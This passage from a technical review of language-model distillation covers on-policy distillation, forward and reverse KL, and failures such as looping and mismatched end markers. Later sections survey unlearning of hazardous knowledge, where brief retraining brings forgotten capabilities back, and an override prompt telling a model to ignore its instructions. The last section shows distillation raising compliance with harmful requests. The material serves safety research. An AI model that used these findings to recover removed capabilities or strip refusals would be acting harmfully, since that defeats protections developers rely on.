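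Agarwal and colleagues distilled a teacher with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 to 800 million. Training the students on their own outputs improved them 2.1 times as much as ordinary distillation did on summaries, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems. On summaries, a student trained on its own outputs for 5% of the articles beat students trained by ordinary distillation on all of them. Researchers disagree about the reason for such gains. Agarwal and colleagues note that a 2019 paper by He and others argued that the mismatch between training texts and a model's own texts may not be critical, but that several later papers found that it makes generated text worse.

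The method also fits the general objective of a property loss plus a preservation loss. In one experiment, Agarwal and colleagues rewarded a student for writing summaries consistent with the article and penalised it for diverging from the teacher. The student's summaries became more consistent than the teacher's. When the penalty had more weight, the summaries were closer to the human-written ones, but their consistency improved less.

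### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence used so far, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ with the teacher's distribution $p$ first, is the forward KL. On-policy distillation often uses the reverse KL, which weights each term by the student's probability:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the teacher is split between A and B:

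| Model | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Broad student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

The narrow student almost never outputs B, although the teacher often does. B contributes 1.91 to the forward KL but only −0.04 to the reverse KL, which weights the log-ratio by the student's tiny probability of B. The broad student often outputs C, which the teacher almost never does, and this contributes 1.20 to the reverse KL and −0.06 to the forward KL.

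A student too small to match its teacher everywhere tends to spread its probability widely when trained with forward KL, even over answers the teacher would rarely give. With reverse KL, it tends to concentrate on a few answers the teacher rates as likely. Agarwal and colleagues found that reverse KL often gave better but less varied summaries, and that the best choice depended on the task.

Most current implementations don't compute the whole sum. They look only at the token $y$ that the student wrote, and give it the score

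$$a = \log p(y) - \log q(y)$$

If the student gives a token 40% probability and the teacher gives it 10%, the score $a$ is $\ln(0.10/0.40) \approx -1.39$, and training makes the token less likely. The average of $-a$ over many student samples approaches the reverse KL.

### Gains in skill and in preservation

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports that this one-token version greatly reduces the computation needed for training. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 60% on AIME24 after fine-tuning on 400,000 worked answers, and on-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimates that reaching 70% by fine-tuning on more worked answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the computation used to write the answers is included. It also cites Alibaba's Qwen team, who reached 74.4% with on-policy distillation,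 compared with 67.6% using reinforcement learning and ten times as many GPU hours.

These are gains in accuracy, but one experiment also measured fidelity. Thinking Machines Lab trained a teacher from a base model by reinforcement learning, then distilled it back into the same base model. The reverse KL on the student's own answers fell almost to zero in fewer than 10 steps. This student started as the model the teacher was trained from, unlike the image classifiers that failed to match their teachers, which started from random weights.

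A further experiment used the method purely for preservation. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, which damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. It then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents. Scores are in percent:

| Model | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 85 |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43 | 45 |
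| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered four of the six lost points without losing the new knowledge. The scores don't show how many individual answers returned to what they had been.

Fine-tuning a model on its own past answers is not a substitute for training it with a frozen teacher. When Thinking Machines Lab did this with Qwen3-32B, the model became worse at following instructions. A possible reason is that each batch is a random sample and differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so each update changes the model a little. The stored answers then no longer quite match what the model would produce, and nothing corrects the drift as a frozen teacher would.

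The method can also teach the student a new behaviour. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B learned to reason more briefly, like its teacher, and maintained its performance. It learned this from the teacher's scores alone, with no reward for solving the task.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Thinking Machines Lab called the reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means the teacher rates the behaviour as likely, but its own example shows a limit to this. When asked how many ice cubes would remain in a hot frying pan, a student treated the question as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the phrases that began the mistake but not to the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it.

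Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, measured how common such agreement is. A Qwen3-8B student wrote 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, and a Qwen3-32B teacher scored every token. Ma counted a token as agreement if $e^{a} - 1 - a$ was at most 0.15, so the teacher's probability for it was between about 0.55 and 1.65 times the student's. The table gives each kind of token as a percentage of all tokens. The second row comes from a separate run on problems the teacher had solved in all four of its own attempts.

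| Problems | Right answer, agreement | Right answer, disagreement | Wrong answer, agreement | Wrong answer, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.6 | 1.6 | 67.8 | 6.0 |
| Always solved by the teacher | 79.4 | 4.7 | 14.8 | 1.2 |

The headline figure for a pair of older Qwen2.5 models was nearly the same, at 67.7%. It is so high partly because the student got only 36% of its answers right, and its wrong answers were 1.6 times as long as its right ones. The teacher was right in only 38% of its own attempts, so it might have given some of the same wrong answers, and a student that repeats those is being faithful to the teacher.

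The second row is stronger evidence. The teacher reliably solves these problems, so a student that gets one wrong has departed from the teacher's behaviour. Yet token-level agreement barely distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, since 93% of the tokens in the wrong answers count as agreement, compared with 94% in the right answers.

These figures describe the models before any on-policy training. Ma then trained students in three ways: on all of their own answers, on only the right ones, and on the right ones with an extra loss that made right answers more likely than wrong ones. In the final students, tokens of agreement on wrong answers made up 28.3%, 27.5% and 33.4% of the total, respectively. With two runs per method, the small differences mean little, but none of the methods came close to removing the problem.

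Ma argues that no rule can find where an answer goes wrong using only each token's local score and the answer's final mark. A sound token before the first mistake can have the same score and mark as a token written after the answer can no longer be rescued, so any such rule treats them alike. Finding the mistake requires more information, such as a correctness label for each step. The teacher could also continue from various points in the student's answer to show where it can no longer rescue the answer.

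### Repetition that the teacher continues

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without chat training. The student agreed with the teacher most when its answers were useless. During training, the share of answers with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One student answered a physics question correctly, then wrote and answered 149 more questions before reaching the length limit.

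Yu and colleagues gave both models texts that repeated the same passage more and more times, to see how the teacher's scores respond to a loop. After 16 repetitions, the KL divergence between the models had fallen by a factor of 63. When one student kept writing "You are a helpful assistant", top-1 agreement was 100% and the median KL was 0.0004, which is nearly perfect by the usual measures of fidelity.

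They also cut off looping answers 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. Language models tend to predict more of a repeated pattern, so once the student is in a loop, the teacher's probabilities provide almost no correction.

Yu and colleagues call this "student-induced teacher hacking", which suggests that training rewards the student for steering the teacher into agreement, but their update can't do that directly. Each token's score depends only on the two models' probabilities for that token, so a token gets no credit for making the models agree more on later tokens. An update that counted later tokens would follow the KL divergence between whole answers more closely, but it could reward the student for steering the teacher.

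Scoring each token separately also has a practical advantage. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that the worst-case variance of the gradient grows with the square of the answer's length under separate scoring, and with its fourth power when each token's score includes the scores of all later tokens. For an answer ten times as long, the worst-case variance is 100 times as high with separate scoring and 10,000 times as high with the alternative.

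### Mismatched end markers

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, found a more mundane cause of endless answers in the same pair of models. A language model ends its answer by producing a special token, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B use different ones. When the student correctly ended an answer, the teacher gave the student's end marker almost no probability, so training taught the student not to stop. When the same student learned from another teacher, JustRL-1.5B, the student's end marker scored −22.5 in one batch, which means the student gave it about 6 billion times the probability that the teacher did.

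The student didn't learn Qwen3-8B's marker instead, because it never wrote it. Computing the full reverse KL would not have helped much. Its gradient on the logit of token $k$ is

$$q_k\left(\log\frac{q_k}{p_k} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\right)$$

while the gradient of the forward KL is $q_k - p_k$. Suppose each model gives its own marker a probability of 99%, the student gives the teacher's marker one in a million, and the teacher gives the student's marker one in a billion. For the teacher's marker, the forward gradient has a size of 0.99 and the reverse gradient about 0.00003. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by computing the reverse KL over 16 tokens at each position instead of one. The share of answers that hit the length limit still rose from 14% to 100%.

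Two simple repairs to the one-token method worked:

| Training | Answers that hit the limit | Length on test problems | Overlap with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers mismatched | 95% | 7,234 tokens | 0.988 |
| Markers treated as the same token | 25% | 3,939 tokens | 0.989 |
| End markers left out of the loss | 25% | 3,761 tokens | about 0.99 |

The last column is the probability the teacher gives to tokens in both models' top 16. It is practically the same for the student that can't stop as for the two that can.

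Some mismatches do much less damage. When Zhang and colleagues heavily penalised an ordinary token such as "The" or "So", the student stopped using it and accuracy fell only slightly. The damage is serious when the teacher gives nearly all the probability to one token that the answer needs and the student never produces that token.

Mismatched markers may also explain much of the looping that Yu and colleagues saw, since they used the same models and don't mention aligning the markers. The mismatch can't explain all of it, because the student was already looping in 16.8% of its answers before training.

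Fu and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in another pair, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OpenThinker3-7B. The two models can split the same text into different tokens, so the teacher may give a low score to a piece of a tag only because it would have split the tag differently. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's average on five mathematics tests from 28.2% to 36.4%, and leaving the problematic special tokens out of the loss raised it further, to 40.7%. Most of that extra gain came from five more correct answers on a single test of 30 problems, so its size is uncertain.

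### What belongs to the idea

The problems with end markers and split tags are implementation faults that a developer can fix in a few lines of code. The neglect of tokens the student never writes comes from the reverse KL, which on-policy distillation doesn't require. Agarwal and colleagues used forward KL on students' own answers in several of their main experiments. But on-policy distillation always relies on the teacher's scores for text the student wrote. Fu and colleagues found that the gaps between the two models' probabilities became more extreme later in long answers, where the text had drifted further from what the teacher would write.

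Most proposed fixes bring back some forward KL. Zhang and colleagues use it only at positions where the student gives too little probability to the tokens the teacher prefers. This raised the average accuracy of base students on four mathematics competitions by 1.7 to 2.5 points over ordinary on-policy distillation, and added at most 7% to the time per step.

TIDE, the method of Yu and colleagues, drops the positions where the models already agree. Where the student most overestimates the probability of the token it wrote, TIDE replaces the score $a$ with $2(e^{a/2}-1)$, which can't fall below −2. Where the student most underestimates the probability of the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, TIDE trains it on those tokens directly. For the pair that had looped, average accuracy on nine mathematics tests rose from 6.9% with the ordinary method to 20.3%, and the share of responses without a final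 answer fell from 65.5% to 5.4%. These results don't show which fault TIDE repaired, because training on the teacher's most likely tokens would also teach the student the teacher's end marker.

Fine-tuning the student on suitable answers first also helps, because the student then writes text on which the teacher's scores are more useful. On-policy training can still narrow the range of its answers afterwards. After such fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student solved an average of 47.0% of problems per attempt. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised this to 50.8%, but lowered the student's estimated chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts from 71.5% to 67.2%. This drop is consistent with the example of the narrow student, and it is a loss for a developer who wants to keep the whole range of a teacher's answers.

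When the teacher and student are well matched, the ordinary method needs little improvement. Yu and colleagues also distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter model from a version of itself trained further with reinforcement learning. The ordinary method raised accuracy from 37.1% to 45.7%, close to the teacher's 49.2%, and TIDE added only one more point. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the two models need compatible patterns of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training. The second condition matters more for teaching new skills than for restoring old ones.

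A student that starts as a copy of its teacher has the same tokens and end markers, and at first nearly the same preferences, so it should avoid the worst of these failures. Thinking Machines Lab's success in restoring Qwen3-8B's behaviour is consistent with this. Even for such a student, token-level agreement isn't a good test, since Ma's models agreed on more than nine tokens in ten even when the answer was wrong. To check whether the student has kept the teacher's behaviour, a developer has to let both models answer the same prompts from the beginning and compare the finished answers.

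## Do matching outputs mean matching interiors?

Two models can give the same answers to every test prompt and still differ in what they could quickly learn to do. This matters most when the added constraint is that the model must lack a capability. A developer may want a language model to lose its knowledge of how to attack computer networks, or its memory of a copyrighted book, and otherwise stay as it was. Researchers call this unlearning, and they use a forget set of text showing what the model should lose and a retain set showing what it should keep.

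A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the knowledge or only stopped using it. To find out which, researchers train the model briefly and measure how fast the ability returns. A model that never had the ability should take much longer to acquire it.

### Unlearning through activations

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Both parts of its loss act on activations. If $h(x)$ is the student's activations at one chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ those of the frozen original, the loss for forget text $x_f$ and retain text $x_r$ is

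$$L = \|h(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \lambda\,\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2$$

averaged over tokens. The vector $u$ is a random direction, fixed before training, and $c$ sets its length. On forget text, the first term drives the activations towards this meaningless target, which later layers struggle to process. The second term is the preservation loss. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, so wherever the preservation loss reaches zero, the outputs are identical to the original's.

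WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. MMLU tests general knowledge in the same format. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

| Model | Biosecurity, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
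| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The overall MMLU score fell only slightly, but scores fell sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to those the model was trained to forget. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia, which did little to prevent these losses.

Li and colleagues also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, which suggests the knowledge was gone. But RMU changes only three layers, so they concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

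Relearning tests support that concession. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used facts about invented authors so that they could train a comparison model that had never seen the facts to be forgotten. They scored how much of the forgotten material each model could reproduce. After RMU, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.054, and brief training on a mixture of forgotten and retained facts raised this to 0.755. The same training raised the comparison model's score only from 0.064 to 0.082. In a 1-billion-parameter model, training on retained facts alone raised the score after RMU from 0.105 to 0.412. The model must still have stored some of the forgotten facts, because that training text didn't contain them.

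RMU may be especially vulnerable to relearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods of RMU's type generally resist relearning less well than methods that directly make the forgotten text less likely, though the order can reverse when the later training is on an unrelated subject.

### Two students of a teacher that never learned Korean

Imperfect unlearning might explain these failures. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when a model's outputs are as good as unlearning could make them.

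They first trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They then trained a second model of the same design on the English alone. They call this second model the oracle and used it as the teacher, because it behaves exactly as a model that doesn't know Korean should.

Two students learned to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on English and Korean text, using KL divergence. One started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other from random weights. The oracle had never seen Korean, so the bilingual student learned to respond to Korean as if it hadn't either. A second experiment used models with 300 million parameters. The original model could add, subtract, multiply and divide, while the oracle had learned only addition and subtraction.

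In both experiments, the KL divergence fell almost to zero for both students. Lee and colleagues then trained the students and the oracle on the forgotten subject for 500 steps, at ten learning rates. At every rate, the student that had started with the capability relearned it much faster. The student that had started from random weights learned about as fast as the oracle. The Korean training used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text the bilingual model was originally trained on.

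### What the outputs leave out

Two students can match a teacher's outputs exactly and still differ internally. Suppose a model's output is $y = abx$, where $b$ detects some pattern in the input and $a$ passes the result on. The teacher always outputs 0. One student matches it with $a=0$ and $b=1$, and another with $a=0$ and $b=0.1$. Both students output 0 for every $x$, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart.

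If we now train both students to output 1 when $x=1$, with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, the gradient on $a$ is $-b$. One step of size 0.5 therefore changes $a$ to $0.5b$ and the output to $0.5b^2$. The first student's output rises to 0.5, because it had kept a strong detector and lost only the connection to the output, while the second's rises to only 0.005.

Something similar probably happened in the bilingual student. The quickest way to imitate the oracle may be to stop using the parts of the network that process Korean. Once the outputs match, the gradient of the KL divergence is zero, so training does not go on to remove those parts. The failure resembles that of Shao and colleagues' image classifiers, which matched a robust teacher on clean photographs without becoming robust to changes in the input. The bilingual student's outputs instead differ from the oracle's in how they respond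 to changes in the weights.

However, relearning speed is only indirect evidence of what a model stores. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that relearning speed also depends on how the weights are scaled in models with 6.9 billion parameters. A student that starts out bilingual might also learn any new language faster. Teaching both students a third language that neither had seen would help to separate this effect from leftover Korean, but Lee and colleagues tested only the forgotten subjects.

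The pattern isn't universal either. *UNO* (2025) applied relearning to image generators. On faces, every unlearned model regained more of the forgotten class than a model retrained without that class, but on handwritten digits every one regained less.

### Starting again, wholly or in part

A developer normally has no oracle to copy, because training one means sorting all of the original training data and retraining from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore tried using models produced by ordinary unlearning methods as teachers. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every token the same probability on forget text. In the bilingual model, this cut the typical probability of the correct Korean token from about 1 in 32 to 1 in 240,000 and barely affected English, but the model still relearned Korean quickly. A student distilled from it, starting with random weights, behaved the same way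 but relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

Distilling from random weights takes about as many training steps as the original training. To reduce this cost, they developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original. The result is the teacher.
2. Make a copy of the teacher and damage all of its weights. The result is the student.
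3. Distil the teacher into the student until the student recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained subject, or has been through the training data once.

The damage in the second step follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the size normally used to initialise a network. At $\alpha=0$ the student is an exact copy of the teacher. At $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$ it is a new random network. In most of the experiments $\beta$ was only 0.1, so the damage consists mainly of shrinking. With $\alpha=0.6$, a weight of 0.050 and a noise value of −0.040 give $0.4 \times 0.050 - 0.06 \times 0.040 = 0.0176$, of which the noise accounts for only −0.0024. Lee and colleagues found that shrinking without any noise can also work.

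A larger $\alpha$ made relearning slower and distillation longer. For Korean, the gain in resistance to relearning was roughly proportional to the extra computation, and even $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to reach about 0.55 before the gain was meaningful. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labelling all of it.

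Stanton and colleagues' image classifiers matched their teachers almost perfectly only when their starting weights were close enough to the teachers'. A developer who wants to preserve behaviour therefore has good reason to start from a copy of the teacher, but that copy also contains the capability the developer wants to remove. UNDO weakens all of the copy's abilities, and distillation then rebuilds whatever the teacher displays on the training text. Abilities that the text rarely calls for may not come back. The 95% target doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the retained subject.

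Damaging only the weights that matter more for the forgotten material than for the rest would avoid some of this. Chen and colleagues found that the total distance a model's weights had moved during unlearning predicted its resistance to relearning poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across 30 models. A score for whether the changes fell on those more relevant weights reached −0.78. (A negative correlation means that a higher score goes with less relearning.) They also built a method that sets such weights to zero. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it kept accuracy on the cybersecurity questions at about 42% after further training on permitted material, but it lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, so the model evidently used the chosen weights for other tasks too.

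### A realistic benchmark

The Korean and multiplication tests used tiny models and skills that are easy to separate from the rest of a model's training. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, using WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. UNDO again made relearning slower than MaxEnt or RMU did alone. But the students scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability.

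Lee and colleagues could use only mild damage, at $\alpha=0.25$, because the model didn't recover from more:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At $\alpha=0.6$, which worked well in the small experiments, the student was guessing. The proposed explanation is too little training. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, while the distillation used 300 million, or 0.015% as many. In the small experiments, recovery at that setting took 20% to 35% of the original amount of data. The same proportions for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what Lee and colleagues used. A large AI company could afford that, but until someone tries it, the claim that UNDO would work as well at this size is an extrapolation.

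Other unlearned models have also relearned quickly. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model regained about 27 points of accuracy on WMDP questions after modest retraining. Some other models tested there regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. In Chen and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model, RMU lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 47.9%. Further training on permitted material alone raised it to 55.2%, compared with 58.3% for the reference model.

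### When the teacher is damaged

Distillation after unlearning preserves the teacher's behaviour, including anything the unlearning broke. In the arithmetic experiments, the teacher unlearned with MaxEnt got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. The teacher unlearned with RMU got 62% and 6.8%, and its student was also less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt teacher's student.

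In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) try to avoid such damage by leaving the teacher's weights unchanged. Their teacher is the original model with an instruction before each question to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student starts as a copy of the same model and learns to match the teacher's 1,000 highest logits without seeing the instruction. Training uses 100 questions about Harry Potter and 100 on other subjects.

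They also tested worse teachers. Some were averages of several models, including one trained to unlearn by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on forget text without limit. Gradient ascent on its own had cut the MMLU score from 61.5% to 36.5% or less. The first two columns of the table show how much each student's answers overlap with the correct ones.

| Teacher | Harry Potter | Other questions | MMLU |
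|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Told to forget Harry Potter | 4.3 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| Told to refuse every question | 15.7 | 50.5 | 60.9 |
| Average of three differently worded instructions | 8.3 | 81.0 | 60.1 |
| Average of one instructed model and two unlearned ones | 7.9 | 58.6 | 45.4 |
| The same, without the loss on other questions | 14.0 | 82.8 | 61.0 |

The student scored 16 points lower on MMLU when the average included the gradient-ascent model. The last row suggests that the damage spread through the loss on other questions, which is there to preserve general knowledge but trains the student to copy the damage when the teacher is damaged. Removing this loss restored the MMLU score, though the student then forgot less about Harry Potter.

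With the good teacher, the student also resisted a prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions. On a larger set of questions, the prompt raised the student's Harry Potter score only from 6.0 to 7.3, but raised the instructed teacher's from 4.5 to 37.6. The student no longer depends on an instruction that someone can override. But like Lee and colleagues' bilingual student, it began as a copy of a model that had the knowledge, so it may still contain it. Zhong and colleagues warn that a model's answers alone cannot show that it has forgotten.

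### Inside ordinary students

Relearning shows that two models differ internally, but not where. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) looks for differences directly, in students distilled simply to make models smaller. It mainly compares GPT2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) with DistilGPT2 (6 layers, 82 million parameters).

The models had to continue a series of numbers scattered through short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". Haskins and Adams subtracted the logit of the last number given from the logit of the correct next number. The difference was 6.11 for GPT2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2, so the teacher gave the correct number about 450 times the probability of the last number given, and the student gave it about 43 times.

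They then disabled individual attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. They did this one component at a time, replacing its activations with averages from scrambled inputs. The table shows how much disabling the most important heads changed the logit difference.

| Role of the head | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Finds similar items earlier in the text | −27.8% | no counterpart found |
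| Detects the numbers | −33.2% | −87.7% |
| Carries the numbers to the final position | −41.6% | −72.8% |
| Finds the last number, to compute the next | −34.9% | −77.6% |

The student had dropped one of the teacher's heads and depended much more heavily on its versions of the others. It had also merged two of the teacher's MLPs that help compute the next number into a single MLP, which resembled both, with cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69. Another of the teacher's MLPs slightly favoured repeating the last number, which is wrong, and the student had no close equivalent.

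Students also depended more than their teachers on single components in two other pairs, BERT with DistilBERT and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with Minitron. Minitron is a 4-billion-parameter model made by removing some of Llama's layers and then distilling. Depending on the pair, disabling a component did on average 2.6 to 4 times as much damage in the student as in the teacher. Some of this difference is expected, since GPT2 has 156 heads and MLPs and DistilGPT2 has 78. If each model spread the work evenly, losing one component would do twice as much damage in the student, but the measured ratio for that pair was 4.

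To compare interiors without inspecting every component by hand, Haskins and Adams match each teacher component to the most similar one in the student and compute

$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(t,s)\in M} S(t,s)\,\big(1 - |I_t - I_s|\big)$$

where $M$ is the set of matched pairs, $S$ the similarity of their activations, and $I$ each component's influence on the task, scaled so that the most influential component in each model has a value of 1. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 1 and 0.7 contributes $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$.

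On the number task, the score was 0.98 for the Llama pair, 0.95 for the GPT2 pair and 0.89 for the BERT pair. The BERT pair had closer logit differences than the GPT2 pair despite its lower score, so Haskins and Adams conclude that models can perform similarly while computing differently. Similarly, activations drifted in some 4-bit students whose outputs stayed close to the teacher's. Haskins and Adams's comparison is weaker than Lee and colleagues' because none of their students matched its teacher's outputs closely. DistilBERT, for example, slightly preferred the wrong number on this task.

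The alignment score can also be high when the student fails. With number words instead of digits, GPT2 favoured the correct answer by 3.81 and DistilGPT2 favoured the wrong one by 1.64, yet their alignment was 0.94. One likely reason is that most components in either model have little influence on such a simple task. The formula counts two components with little influence as a match, and the average gives them as much weight as the few that determine the answer.

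## Does the student keep the teacher's refusals?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a crime. Distillation data usually covers other topics, so the preservation loss rarely compares the student and teacher on a request the teacher would refuse.

A distilled student may comply with harmful requests because it failed to acquire the teacher's refusals or because it lost refusals of its own. Suppose the teacher complies with 5% of harmful requests and the distilled student with 30%. If the student also complied with 30% before distillation, it did not acquire the teacher's refusals, but if it complied with 5%, it lost refusals it already had. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they test the student both before and after distillation.

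*DART* (2026) reports that a student model learned to reason like its teacher but didn't pick up the implicit constraints that keep the teacher's answers safe. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) tested a medical student model on 50 harmful prompts and found that its share of unsafe answers rose from 46% before distillation to 86% after it, compared with 66% for its teacher.

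### Harmless training in chat format

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used distillation to train three small chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each student learned from a larger model of the same family, using 11,435 harmless instructions. The loss gave equal weight to the dataset's answers and to the forward KL divergence from the teacher. They trained the students with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them.

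They also varied the template, the format around each question. One option was a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, as in normal use. The other was plain text without those tokens. In the main tests, every student answered in chat format.

SORRY-Bench and HarmBench are sets of harmful requests, and the table shows the percentage that each model complied with. ROUGE-L measures usefulness by the overlap between a model's answers to harmless questions and reference answers.

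| Student | Training | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 26.7 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| | Distilled, plain text | 27.4 | 29.8 | 24.8 |
| | Distilled, chat | 30.9 | 39.8 | 29.0 |
| | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat | 28.7 | 22.5 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 16.0 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| | Distilled, plain text | 19.2 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| | Distilled, chat | 51.4 | 19.6 | 30.2 |
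| | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat | 53.2 | 13.3 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | None | 36.3 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
| | Distilled, plain text | 34.9 | 17.8 | 24.0 |
| | Distilled, chat | 41.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 |
| | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat | 41.7 | 31.9 | 29.2 |

Distillation in chat format made every student more useful and more willing to comply with harmful requests. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same data weakened refusals about as much in Qwen, and in Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Most of the weakening therefore seems to come from further training on harmless data, with or without a teacher. Llama's HarmBench score is the main exception, and it depends on the loss function. With reverse KL instead of forward KL, Llama complied with 26.6% of requests after training in chat format and 12.6% after training in plain text.

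Some students may also have been copying their teachers accurately. Budathoki and colleagues describe their teachers in one table as fine-tuned. When they fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Gemma in chat format, its compliance with SORRY-Bench requests rose from 12.1% to 46.4%. If a model like that was the teacher, a student that complied with 51.4% of the requests was imitating it fairly well. The Qwen teacher complied with 38.8%, more than its student did before distillation, so copying it would not have taught the student to refuse more often.

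### What the template does

The students' answers depend on the formats of both models, as a further test on two of them shows:

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 16.0 | 12.2 |
| Plain | Plain | 19.2 | 29.8 |
| Plain | Chat | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Chat | Plain | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4 | 39.8 |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage. But changing either model's format from chat to plain removed nearly all of it, which better fits the explanation that mismatched formats reduce the damage. A teacher given the question in a different format from the student may predict a different style of answer, so the student may learn less. We can't check this because the comparison includes no usefulness scores for the mismatched pairs.

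Plain-text training also protects refusals less than the main table suggests. When the researchers tested the students in plain text, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% for the original model. For Qwen, the figure rose from 44.9% to 57.7%, slightly more than after chat training. The chat-trained Gemma student complied with 71.5% of requests, 52 points more than the original model. Testing only in chat format can therefore miss much of the damage.

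To look inside the students, Budathoki and colleagues used the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations $\bar h$ on harmful and harmless prompts, scaled to length one:

$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\|\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}\|}$$

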